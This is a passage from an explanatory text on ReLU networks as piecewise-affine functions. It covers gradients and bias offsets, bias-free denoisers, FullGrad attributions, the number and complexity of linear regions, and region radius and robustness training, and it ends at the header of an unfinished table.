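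In the example network, the gradient is (9, 3) throughout region 1110, so moving from (2, 1) to (3, 2) raises the output by 12, from 10 to 22. If we changed the output bias from 1 to 991, the same move would raise the output from 1,000 to 1,012, and every gradient would stay the same. Hidden biases can have a similar effect. Raising the bias of $a_3$ from −2 to −1 adds 3 to the output at (2, 1) but leaves the gradient there at (9, 3), because no ReLU switches on or off.

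One forward pass is enough to recover the offset, so its absence from the gradient is a problem mainly when someone looks at the gradient alone, for example as a heat map over an image's pixels.

### How much depends on the offset

The offset is the value that the region's affine function would take at the zero input, which often lies outside the region. In region 1110 the offset is −11, but the network's output at (0, 0) is 1.

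Its size depends on which input we choose to call zero. Suppose that we subtract a fixed vector $m$ from every input, as image pipelines often do, and adjust the first-layer biases to compensate. The network computes the same outputs as before, but its local function is now

$$f = \nabla f \cdot (x - m) + (c + \nabla f \cdot m).$$

The offset changes while the gradient stays the same. With $m = (2, 1)$, the offset on 1110 becomes 10, which is the entire output at (2, 1).

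*Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation* (2023) split the logits of classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet into the gradient part and the offset, then picked a class from each part alone. The offset reproduced most of the networks' predictions, and the gradient part did not. The offset carries information about the image because it varies with the activation pattern from region to region. The split also depends on which input is chosen as zero. Still, a gradient map of such a network can leave out most of what determines the predicted class.

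### Networks without biases

If every bias is zero, so is every offset, and the gradient at an input does determine the output there:

$$f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x.$$

In a ReLU network without biases, $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$ wherever the gradient exists. This follows from the fact that $\mathrm{ReLU}(kz) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any $k > 0$. Multiplying the input by $k$ therefore multiplies every layer's outputs by $k$, so $f(kx) = k f(x)$, a property called positive homogeneity. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ gives $\nabla f(kx) \cdot x = f(x)$, and setting $k = 1$ gives the result.

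In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input by a positive factor doesn't change the sign of any pre-activation, so a region that contains $x$ also contains every positive multiple of $x$. The regions are therefore cones with their tips at the origin, and the gradient is constant along each ray from the origin.

If we remove the biases from the example network, the pre-activations at (2, 1) are 1, 3, 7 and −2. The pattern is still 1110 and the gradient is still (9, 3), but the output is now 21, which equals 9 × 2 + 3 × 1. Doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles the output to 42.

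For a bias-free classifier, brightening an image by a factor $k$ multiplies every logit by $k$. The predicted class stays the same, but the softmax becomes more confident. This homogeneity also simplifies integrated gradients, an explanation method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that averages gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the actual input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that if the reference is zero, one gradient is enough to compute integrated gradients exactly for these networks.

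### Bias-free image denoisers

A denoiser takes a noisy image and estimates the clean one. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) used homogeneity to build denoisers that work on much stronger noise than they were trained on (*Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*).

They first measured the offset of ordinary denoisers, which is itself an image because the network has one output per pixel. One network was trained on noise with a standard deviation of up to 55, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Its offset was small for noise in that range but grew sharply for stronger noise, where the network removed far less noise than the image contained.

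They then removed every additive constant from the network, including those in batch normalisation. After training on noise of at most 10, the bias-free version still denoised an image with noise of 90 well, while the ordinary version did poorly. They found the same difference in all four architectures they tried.

Homogeneity explains part of this. For a clean image $x$ and noise $n$,

$$f(x + n) = 9\,f\big(\tfrac{1}{9}x + \tfrac{1}{9}n\big).$$

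If $n$ has a standard deviation of 90, the scaled noise has a standard deviation of 10, which is within the training range. But the scaled image has only a ninth of the usual contrast. The network is not guaranteed to handle such faint images well, so the explanation is incomplete. Mohan and his co-authors likewise conclude only that bias prevents the generalisation and that removing the bias allows it.

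With no offset, each output pixel is a weighted sum of the input pixels, and the weights are a row of the Jacobian. In the denoising networks examined, the weights in each row summed to one, so each row computed a local average. The averages followed the edges of objects and covered a wider area when the noise was stronger. *JaRS* (2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which generate images by repeated denoising, and uses the row sums to locate parts of an image that a model has memorised.

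The Jacobian also discards most of the image's dimensions. Mohan and colleagues measured how many it keeps by the sum of its squared singular values, $d$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ per pixel, the noise left in the output has total variance $\sigma^2 d$. They found that $d$ falls roughly as $1/\sigma$, so the squared error grows in proportion to $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$. They caution that this analysis is very local, because small changes to the image switch ReLUs on or off, which changes the Jacobian.

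Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, built a modern network of this kind with 0.82 million parameters and trained it on noise of up to about 64. On noise of 200, the network raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, from 7.4 to 20.0 decibels. Two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence for homogeneity. Markou clipped the noisy images to the valid pixel range, which cuts off much of the strongest noise, and he didn't train a version with biases for comparison.

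Markou did check the homogeneity itself by scaling the input by various factors, and the relative errors were below 0.0001. A single layer normalisation raised the error to about 0.9, because it divides its input by a measure of that input's size, so scaling the input hardly affects the result. His network's Jacobian was also far from symmetric, whereas Mohan and his co-authors found the Jacobians of their earlier networks approximately symmetric and described the denoiser as a projection onto image features. That description may therefore not fit Markou's network.

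### Full-gradients account for the offset

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, extended the bias-free identity to networks with biases. If we multiply the input and all the biases by $k$, every pre-activation is again multiplied by $k$, so $f(kx; kb) = k f(x; b)$. Differentiating with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives

$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

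The offset equals the sum, over all biases, of each bias times the output's derivative with respect to it. For a hidden bias, that derivative is the neuron's downstream slope if the neuron is on and zero if it is off. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradient and the bias terms together the full-gradient. The table shows this calculation for the example network at (2, 1).

| Source | Value | Derivative of $f$ | Contribution |
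|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bias of $a_1$ | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bias of $a_2$ | −1 | 6 | −6 |
| Bias of $a_3$ | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| Bias of $a_4$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output bias | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The inputs contribute 21 and the biases contribute −11, so the output is 10. At (3, 2), in the same region, the inputs contribute 33 and the biases still contribute −11.

In real networks, the biases have to include the constants in batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored average from each pre-activation. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these constants are often much larger than the explicit biases.

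The sum of the bias terms depends only on the function, but the individual terms depend on how the network computes it. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10) - 10$ computes $x$ for inputs above −10, and its two biases contribute 10 and −10. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the same function on that range with no biases. A large bias term therefore does not necessarily mean that anything important happens at that neuron.

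### A zero gradient with a nonzero output

The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ its ReLU is off, so the gradient is 0 but the output is 1. This is called saturation. The zero gradient correctly means that small changes to $x$ have no effect, but we can't determine the output from it, because the gradient would also be 0 if the output stayed at 50 instead of 1.

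At $x = 2$, the full-gradient assigns 0 to the input, 1 to the outer bias and 0 to the bias inside the ReLU. These contributions add up to the output, but the input's contribution is 0 even though lowering $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. At $x = 0$, the input still contributes 0 and the outer bias still contributes 1, but the inner bias contributes −1. The full-gradient therefore attributes the entire difference between the two outputs to the inner bias, although only the input changed. Explaining why the output is 1 rather than 0 requires a comparison with another input, which is why integrated gradients use a reference.

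### Can one score per input explain the output?

Many explanation methods produce a saliency map, which gives each input one score. Srinivas and Fleuret claim that no saliency map can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. Weak dependence requires the scores to be constant within a region and to depend only on the slope and offset there. Completeness requires a fixed rule that recovers the output from the scores and the input.

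They prove this by contradiction. The slope and offset together contain $D + 1$ numbers, but the map contains only $D$, so some pair of different affine functions must have the same scores. The rule then gives both functions the same output at every input in the region. But affine functions that agree throughout a region are identical, which contradicts the choice of two different functions.

This argument has a gap, because $D$ numbers can encode $D + 1$. With one input, we could interleave the digits of the slope and the offset, so that 3.14 and 2.71 become the single score 32.1741, from which both can be recovered. The proof works if we also require the scores to vary continuously with the slope and offset, since any continuous map from $D + 1$ independent numbers to $D$ must give the same scores to some different combinations of slope and offset. This requirement is mild, because scores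 that changed abruptly whenever a weight changed slightly would be hard to interpret.

A second version of completeness requires a rule to recover only the difference between the outputs at $x$ and at a reference input. If the two inputs are in the same region, the gradient is enough, because the offset cancels. If they are in different regions, the rule also needs the difference between the two offsets, so gradients alone are again not enough. Neither version is a problem for networks without biases, because their offsets are zero.

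Building a complete map for the example network shows the conflict. Multiplying each input by its derivative and splitting the offset of −11 equally between the two inputs gives scores of 12.5 and −2.5 at (2, 1), which add up to 10. At (3, 2), the same method gives 21.5 and 0.5. The score for $x_2$ changes sign even though the network computes the same affine function at both points.

Weak dependence makes sense if the scores describe how the output would respond to a change, but less sense if they describe contributions. If apples cost 3 each and pears 2, the bill is the same linear function for every customer, but two apples contribute 6 to a bill and twenty contribute 60. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output. Scores that meet this definition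 have to vary with the quantities, even when there is no offset.

Completeness is also debatable for a classifier. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the absolute level of a logit has no effect on the prediction. The differences between logits do affect it, but each is an affine function with its own offset, so the impossibility applies to them too.

The restriction to one score per input is the easiest to give up. Reporting the offset as one extra number satisfies both of the other conditions. The full-gradient also satisfies them, but it adds a number for every bias, far more than are needed just to recover the output. The per-bias numbers show where in the network the offset comes from.

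### Do the bias terms improve explanations?

Srinivas and Fleuret combine full-gradients into a single map, called FullGrad, to display them as an image. They take the absolute value of each layer's bias terms, rescale them to the range from 0 to 1, enlarge them to the size of the image and add them to a similar map for the inputs. The result is again one score per pixel, so they acknowledge that it can't satisfy both conditions, and experiments have to show whether it is useful.

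They ran two main tests:

- In the pixel-perturbation test, they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked least important in ImageNet photographs and measured how much the top logit of a VGG-16 network changed. They chose the least important pixels because blacking out random pixels had confused the network about as much as blacking out the supposedly important ones. FullGrad caused the smallest change.
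- In the retraining test, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from every image in CIFAR-100, retrained a nine-layer network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. A good method should remove the useful pixels and lower the accuracy. FullGrad lowered it the most, averaged over three runs.

Srinivas and Fleuret show these results only as curves, but they give numbers for a smaller perturbation test on MNIST digits. The table shows the fractional change in the output, where a smaller change is better.

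| Pixels removed | Random | Gradient | Integrated gradients | FullGrad | FullGrad without absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Integrated gradients did best here. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect this is because MNIST pixels are either black or white, and removed pixels are black. The ranking changed in another test, which removed pixels to turn an 8 into a 3. FullGrad without absolute values scored 12.9 on average, the plain gradient 11.9, integrated gradients 10.8 and ordinary FullGrad 8.3, with a spread of about 20 around each average. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that no method was consistently better.

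Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, questioned whether the biases were responsible for FullGrad's success. She set the biases of more than 20 ImageNet classifiers to zero. Most of those with batch normalisation stopped working, but five of the six without it lost less than 1% in accuracy. She then gradually shrank the biases of ResNet-50, which has batch normalisation, to zero while retraining it, and the network kept over 99% of its performance. So a network may depend heavily on its biases after ordinary training without needing them for the task.

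The bias-free ResNet-50 directly tests completeness, since its inputs account for the whole output. Its best saliency maps were no better than those of the original network. In VGG-16, maps built from the activations of hidden layers beat maps built from the biases in every layer, and the sum of the activation maps from just the top three layers beat FullGrad. Grabska-Barwińska therefore attributes FullGrad's success to combining several layers rather than to an exact account of the output. Her version of FullGrad combined the biases layer by layer instead of feature by feature, so the comparison isn't exact, but this difference doesn't affect the ResNet-50 result.

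### Gradients everywhere fix the function up to a constant

The gradient at one input does not determine the offset of the affine function on that region. But if we know the gradient in every region, a single output value is enough to determine the whole function. Suppose two networks have the same gradient almost everywhere. Their difference has zero gradient, so it is constant on each region where both are affine. It is also continuous, so it can't jump to another constant at a boundary. The two networks therefore differ by one constant, which is zero if they have the same output at any one input.

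In the example, suppose we know all the gradients and that $f(2, 1) = 10$. Then the output on region 1110 is $9x_1 + 3x_2 - 11$. On its edge with 0110, where $x_1 = x_2 = t$, the output is $12t - 11$. The gradient on 0110 is (6, 6), so its offset must also be −11. On the edge with 1100, $3x_1 + x_2 = 4$, so the output is $3 \cdot 4 - 11 = 1$. Since the gradient on 1100 is zero, the output is 1 throughout that region. Continuing this way gives the offsets of all ten regions. The regions have 30 parameters in total. The gradients give 20 of them, the known output gives one, and continuity gives the other nine.

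Recovering several outputs from their gradients requires one known value of each output. For the digit classifier, the gradients of the ten logits don't determine the constant added to each logit, but only the differences between these constants affect which digit the network predicts.

The boundaries between regions also carry information, as their bends showed. Rolnick and Körding proved that, under fairly general conditions, the boundaries alone determine the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. In the example, rescaling $a_3$ to have incoming weights 2 and 4, bias −4 and outgoing weight 1.5 would leave $f$ unchanged. Some networks have further symmetries, and these networks occupy a positive volume of parameter space.

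The boundaries don't determine the output layer, because doubling $f$ or adding 5 to it moves none of them. But once we know the hidden layers, we can find the output weight of each neuron in the last hidden layer from the jump in the gradient where that neuron switches. Only the output bias then remains unknown, because no gradient depends on it.

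## How many regions are there, and how far does the region around an input extend?

The gradients of all regions and one output value are enough to reconstruct a network, but only if there are few enough regions to list. The digit network has 100 hidden neurons and, for almost all weights, $2^{100}$ regions, or about $10^{30}$, which is too many to list. We can still ask how the number of regions grows with the size of the network, and how far a single region extends around a given input.

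### The most regions a network can have

A single hidden layer cuts the input space with one hyperplane per neuron. With two inputs these are lines, and we can count the regions by drawing one line at a time. The $n$-th line crosses the earlier lines in at most $n - 1$ points, which divide the new line into at most $n$ pieces. Each piece cuts one region in two. The plane starts as one region, so $n$ lines make at most $1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + n)$ regions, which is 11 for four lines and 37 for eight.

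For $n$ hyperplanes and $d$ inputs, Zaslavsky proved in 1975 that the maximum is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j},$$

and that hyperplanes reach it exactly when they are in general position. For a fixed number of inputs, this grows only as a power of $n$.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that deep networks can have many more linear regions than shallow ones, and compared the reason to folding paper. If the first layer maps several parts of the input space onto the same outputs, then each boundary the next layer creates among those outputs appears in all of those parts, just as one cut through folded paper makes several holes.

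Two neurons are enough to fold one input:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 1 to 2. The next layer can include the subtraction in its own weights, so folding needs no extra layer. (The paper's main text gives the folding neurons biases that are half as large as the calculation in its appendix requires. Anyone who copies them will get folds of half the intended length.)

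In a network with two inputs, a first layer of four neurons can fold both inputs. The square from 0 to 2 in each direction consists of four unit squares, and the layer maps each of them onto the same unit square. A second layer of four neurons can cut that unit square into 11 regions, so the original square contains $4 \times 11 = 44$ regions, with a few more outside it. Eight neurons can therefore make at least 44 regions in two layers of four, but at most 37 in one layer. Two layers of four can make at most 121 regions, because the first layer makes at most 11 and the second cuts each of those into at most 11.

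Folding again in every further layer gives the general result. A network with $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, each at least $d$, can have at least

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_i}{d} \right\rfloor^{d}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n_L}{j}$$

affine pieces, and so at least as many regions. The table evaluates both formulas for two inputs.

| Hidden neurons | Maximum in one layer | Attainable in layers of four |
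|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 8 | 37 | 44 |
| 12 | 79 | 176 |
| 16 | 137 | 704 |
| 20 | 211 | 2,816 |
| 40 | 821 | 2,883,584 |

Each extra layer of four units multiplies the attainable number of regions by four. This growth requires layers that are wide compared with the input. If every layer is as wide as the input, each factor in the product is 1 and the formula gives no benefit from depth.

### Counting the regions of a given network

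These formulas describe the best choice of weights. Counting the regions for a particular set of weights is a different problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of "linear region" in the literature, including activation regions and affine pieces, and proved that counting is #P-hard under all six, even for networks with one hidden layer. #P contains counting problems such as finding how many solutions a logical formula has, and most researchers believe that no algorithm can solve the hardest of them in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

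The proof starts from a problem already known to be #P-hard, which is to count the cells into which a set of hyperplanes through the origin divides space. Pick a point that lies on none of the hyperplanes, and choose the sign of each weight vector $w_i$ so that $w_i \cdot x$ is positive there. Then build the network

$$f(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x).$$

Its regions are the cells. Its affine pieces are also the cells, because no two cells have the same gradient. The gradient in a cell is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on there. Suppose two cells had the same gradient. After removing the neurons that are on in both, the remaining weight vectors of the two cells would have equal sums. But at any point $x$ inside the first cell, the first sum has a positive dot product with $x$ and the second has a negative one. An algorithm that could count either regions or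 pieces would therefore also count the cells.

It is much easier to tell whether a network with one hidden layer has any creases. Only neurons that share a hyperplane can cancel each other's creases, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, so we can group the neurons by hyperplane and check each group.

With two hidden layers, even this becomes NP-hard. Stargalla and colleagues turn a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and has a small bump at each solution if it does. Take the formula "not $x_1$, and either $x_1$ or $x_2$", whose only solution is $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$. The network is

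$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(T(x) + \tfrac{1}{3} - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)\big),$$

where $T$ is a sum of ReLUs that is zero at the four corners of the unit square and negative everywhere else. At (0, 1), both inner ReLUs are 0 and the output is ⅓. At each of the other corners, one of the inner ReLUs equals 1 and the output is 0. Away from the corners, $T$ keeps the output at 0. Anyone who could quickly tell whether such networks are affine could therefore quickly tell whether logical formulas have solutions.

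It follows that checking whether two networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can estimate the number of pieces of such networks, even to within an exponentially large factor. These results for deeper networks apply to affine pieces and related definitions, but not to activation regions. A network has more than one activation region whenever any first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight, so checking whether there is more than one is trivial.

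All of this concerns the worst case. Gaines and Bi were able to list every region of their small networks.

### Typical networks have far fewer regions

A network can also have as few as one region, as it does when all its weights are zero. Hanin and Rolnick studied where ordinary networks fall between this minimum and the exponential maximum. They proved that networks with random weights are much closer to the minimum than networks built with the folding construction.

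They illustrate the difference with a sawtooth function that Telgarsky constructed in 2015, which has $2^n$ teeth but needs only $3n + 4$ neurons. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases destroyed most of the teeth. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change to the weights can't remove any affine piece, because each piece has a positive volume. Random weights therefore have some chance of producing as many pieces as the best construction, though Montúfar and colleagues added that this chance may be very small.

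Hanin and Rolnick's theorem assumes that the weights have a joint probability density, and that any group of biases has one too, given all the other parameters. The usual random starting weights meet the first condition, but biases that all start at zero violate the second.

To follow the proof, imagine moving an input along a line. Let $s(x)$ be the weighted sum that a neuron receives before it adds its bias $b$, so the neuron switches on or off where $s(x) = -b$. Over a short stretch of length $dx$, the sum changes by $|s'(x)|\,dx$. The neuron switches within this stretch only if $-b$ happens to lie in the interval that the sum passes through. The probability of this is the length of the interval times $\rho(s(x))$, where $\rho$ is the probability density of $-b$. Adding this up over a segment $I$ and over all neurons gives

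$$\mathbb{E}[\text{crossings in } I] = \sum_{j} \int_I \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_j(s_j(x))\,|s_j'(x)|\big]\,dx.$$

The full theorem counts only crossings that affect the output, and extends the argument to boundaries in higher dimensions.

If the slopes and densities stay below fixed limits, each neuron adds at most a fixed number of crossings per unit length, whichever layer it is in. The number of regions along a line then grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Depth matters only through the slopes $s_j'$. In the sawtooth, the slopes double with each fold, so later neurons switch exponentially often. With the usual random weights, whose variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, the average slope is at most

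$$C \exp\Big(C \sum_k \frac{1}{n_k}\Big),$$

where $n_k$ is the width of hidden layer $k$ and $C$ doesn't depend on the architecture. For $L$ layers of width $n$, the sum is $L/n$. The limit is therefore useful for networks that are wide compared with their depth, but it grows exponentially for very deep and narrow ones, which is also the shape that the sawtooth needs.

Hanin and Rolnick tested the prediction on fully connected networks with three or more hidden layers, which they trained on MNIST to an accuracy of 95–98%. They counted the regions exactly along lines through the zero input and a random training image. The number of regions was very close to the number of neurons at the start of training and stayed within a small factor of it throughout.

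We can't infer much from this count about the surroundings of an actual digit. The initial biases had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so most boundaries passed close to the zero input. From the variances used, we can calculate that half of the first layer's crossings were within 0.02 of it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, moving that far is equivalent to brightening one black pixel by 2% of its range.

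Their second count is more relevant because it covers a plane in input space through three training images, a 0, a 1 and a 2. The network had three hidden layers of 64 neurons. They expected the number of regions in a plane to be on the order of the square of the number of neurons, which is $192^2$ or roughly 40,000, and the exact count was of that order. One layer of 192 neurons can make at most 18,529 regions in a plane, so the deep network's count was of the same order as a shallow network's maximum. With the folding construction, three layers of 64 neurons can make about 2.2 billion.

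A network can have a modest number of regions along a line or in a plane and still have an enormous number in total. Hanin and Rolnick suggested, but did not prove, that the total grows as the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

The gradient at one input remains valid up to the region radius, which is the distance from the input to the nearest boundary. We don't need to count regions to find this distance.

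Inside the region, every pre-activation is affine, so a step $d$ changes $z_j$ by exactly $\nabla z_j \cdot d$. To switch neuron $j$, the step has to change $z_j$ by $|z_j|$. The most efficient direction is along the gradient, where each unit of distance changes $z_j$ by $\|\nabla z_j\|$, so the shortest step has length $|z_j| / \|\nabla z_j\|$. The region radius is the smallest of these lengths:

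$$r(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|}.$$

The boundaries of later neurons can be treated as flat here, even though they bend. They bend only where they meet the boundary of an earlier neuron, and no boundary is closer to the input than the radius, so all the affine formulas hold up to that distance.

For the example network at (2, 1), the calculation is as follows.

| Neuron | $z$ | $\nabla z$ | $\lVert\nabla z\rVert$ | Distance |
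|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | (1, −1) | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| $a_2$ | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| $a_3$ | 3 | (3, 1) | 3.162 | 0.949 |
| $a_4$ | −2 | (0, −2) | 2 | 1 |

The radius is 0.707, and the nearest point on the boundary is (1.5, 1.5), where $a_1$ turns off.

The radius measures how far the region extends in its shortest direction, and the region can extend much further in others. From (2, 1), the expansion was still exact at (100, 50), about 110 units away. When the input has many dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to the shortest one. A random direction in 784 dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/28 along any given neuron's gradient. If an input moving in that direction is approaching the neuron's hyperplane at all, it has to travel roughly 28 times as far to reach it as it would by the shortest path.

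The gradient can also stay constant beyond the radius, since an affine piece can span several regions. At (0.6, 0.5) in the example, the nearest boundaries are 0.071 away, but $f$ stays at 1 up to a distance of 0.538. In cases like this one, the formula for $r(x)$ gives only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest jump in the gradient, although Hanin and Rolnick state it as the exact distance.

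*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) extends the formula to other ways of measuring distance. If we measure a step by its largest change to any single input, we divide $|z_j|$ by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of by the gradient's length. At (2, 1), this gives a radius of 0.5, because changing both inputs by 0.5 reaches the boundary at (1.5, 1.5). If we measure a step by the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs, we divide by the largest absolute value among the gradient's entries, and the radius is 1.

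Computing the radius requires the gradient of every hidden neuron, and running backpropagation once per neuron is slow. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) compute these gradients faster by freezing every ReLU in its state at the given input, which makes the network affine. They then feed the network the zero vector and, for each input coordinate, a vector with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. A neuron's derivative with respect to a coordinate is its pre-activation for that coordinate's vector minus its pre-activation for the zero vector. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 785 forward passes, which can run in parallel, give the gradients of all neurons.

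### How small regions are in trained networks

Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest region boundary. The points had the same average and variance in each pixel as MNIST images, and real training and test images gave similar results. Across network sizes and stages of training, the average distance was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. For 192 neurons, this is between 0.002 and 0.008.

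It makes sense that the radius shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, because it is the smallest of many distances. If $N$ distances were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and $a$, the smallest would be $a/(N+1)$ on average. The distances in a real network are neither independent nor uniform, but the smallest of them still behaved in much the same way on average. The distances for individual points varied over many orders of magnitude.

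Lee and colleagues computed the radius for all 10,000 MNIST test images in a four-layer fully connected network with 98% accuracy. The median was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. They also computed the Jacobian at each image and found 10,000 different ones. Inputs in the same affine piece must have the same Jacobian, so every test image was in a different piece.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels is 0.0039, more than six times the median radius of 0.0006. The smallest change we can make to a stored image is therefore larger than the radius, but it usually isn't in the direction of the nearest boundary, so it may not leave the region. When Lee and colleagues measured steps by the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the median radius was 0.0053. For the median image, we can thus change any one pixel by one grey level and stay in the region,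 but for at least one pixel, changing it by two levels takes us outside.

We can also judge a region's size by comparing its radius with the distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The affine functions of the current region give a candidate for the nearest decision boundary. Croce and colleagues proved that if this candidate is closer than the region radius, it is the true nearest boundary, and the distance to it is the size of the smallest change that can alter the prediction. If the candidate is further away, the prediction cannot change within the region radius, but how far beyond that radius this holds is unknown.

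In ordinary trained networks, the candidate was almost never within the radius. In networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, it was within the radius for 0.02% of MNIST test images, 0.37% of Fashion-MNIST clothing images and 1.12% of German traffic signs. In convolutional networks, the proportion was 0.00% for all three datasets. For nearly every input, therefore, the nearest boundary between regions is closer than the local estimate of the decision boundary.

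These measurements are from 2019 and cover small networks and simple images. If the radius kept shrinking in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, it would be about a millionth in a network with a million neurons, but none of these experiments tested networks of that size.

### Training a network to have larger regions

The radius formula suggests two ways to enlarge the region around a data point: move the pre-activations away from zero, or make their gradients smaller. Lee and colleagues first tried adding the radius itself to the training objective. This is difficult to optimise because the radius depends only on the single closest neuron and contains a division by a gradient's length. They replaced it with a penalty on every hidden neuron,

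$$\|\nabla z_j\|^2 + C \max(0,\, 1 - |z_j|),$$

averaged over all neurons. The first term keeps the gradient small and the second pushes the pre-activation at least 1 away from zero. The number $C$ sets the balance between them.

Computing the penalty requires the gradient of every neuron at every training step. With ordinary backpropagation, one step took 312 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for normal training. The paper's parallel method reduced this to 27 milliseconds, and estimating the gradients from three random pixels instead of all 784 reduced it to 3 milliseconds, with comparable results. The table shows how the penalty affects the radius at the MNIST test images. Its third column gives the number of different affine pieces that contain the 10,000 images.

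| Training | Accuracy | Pieces | 25th percentile | Median radius | 75th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0091 |
| With penalty | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0037 | 0.0092 | 0.0182 | 0.1070 |
| With stronger penalty | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0125 | 0.0297 | 0.0604 | 0.4345 |

The median radius grew about 15-fold with no loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. In the last network, some similar-looking digits with different labels, such as 1s and 7s, were in the same region, so a single affine function had to separate them. The median radius in that network was still only equivalent to changing one pixel by about eight grey levels.

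They also trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to identify speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. The median radius grew from 0.00006 to 0.0002 at the same accuracy, and to 0.0012 when accuracy was one percentage point lower. They chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, so results on new recordings may be worse.

For a larger test, Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on Caltech-256, which contains photographs in 256 categories. Each image has about 270,000 input values, too many for them to compute the radius. Instead, they measured how much the gradient of the correct class's logit changed when every pixel could change by up to 8/256. They call this measure gradient distortion and calculate it by summing the absolute changes in all the gradient's entries. They estimated the average distortion from 8,000 random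 changes to each image. To look for the largest distortion, they used a genetic algorithm, which improves random guesses by trial and error. They didn't use gradient-based search because it would need the network's Hessian, which is zero inside every region.

| | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.7% | 80.8% |
| Average distortion, median image | 777.4 | 732.0 |
| Largest distortion found, median image | 1118.2 | 1046.7 |
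| Largest distortion found, worst image | 5473.5 | 3882.8 |

The improvement for the median image was only about 6%, far less than the gains in radius on MNIST. Part of it may also be due to smaller gradients rather than more stable ones, because the penalty shrinks the gradients of the hidden neurons and the distortion is not divided by the size of the original gradient. The gradient was much less stable than the prediction. The changes that most distorted the gradient altered the predicted class for only 42 of the 1,024 tested images with ordinary training and 40 with the penalty.

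### Larger regions make robustness easier to prove

Croce and colleagues enlarged regions for a different purpose, to guarantee that no small change to an image could make a network misclassify it. Their penalty applies to training images that are too close to a region boundary or decision boundary, or that are on the wrong side of a decision boundary.

The table shows results for changes of length at most 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 for traffic signs and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. In each cell, the first number is the percentage for ordinary training and the second is the percentage with the penalty. "Errors found" are images that the network already misclassified or that an attack could make it misclassify. "Errors not ruled out" also include images for which the verification methods neither found an error nor proved that there was none.

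| Dataset and network | Ordinary test error | Errors found | Errors not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
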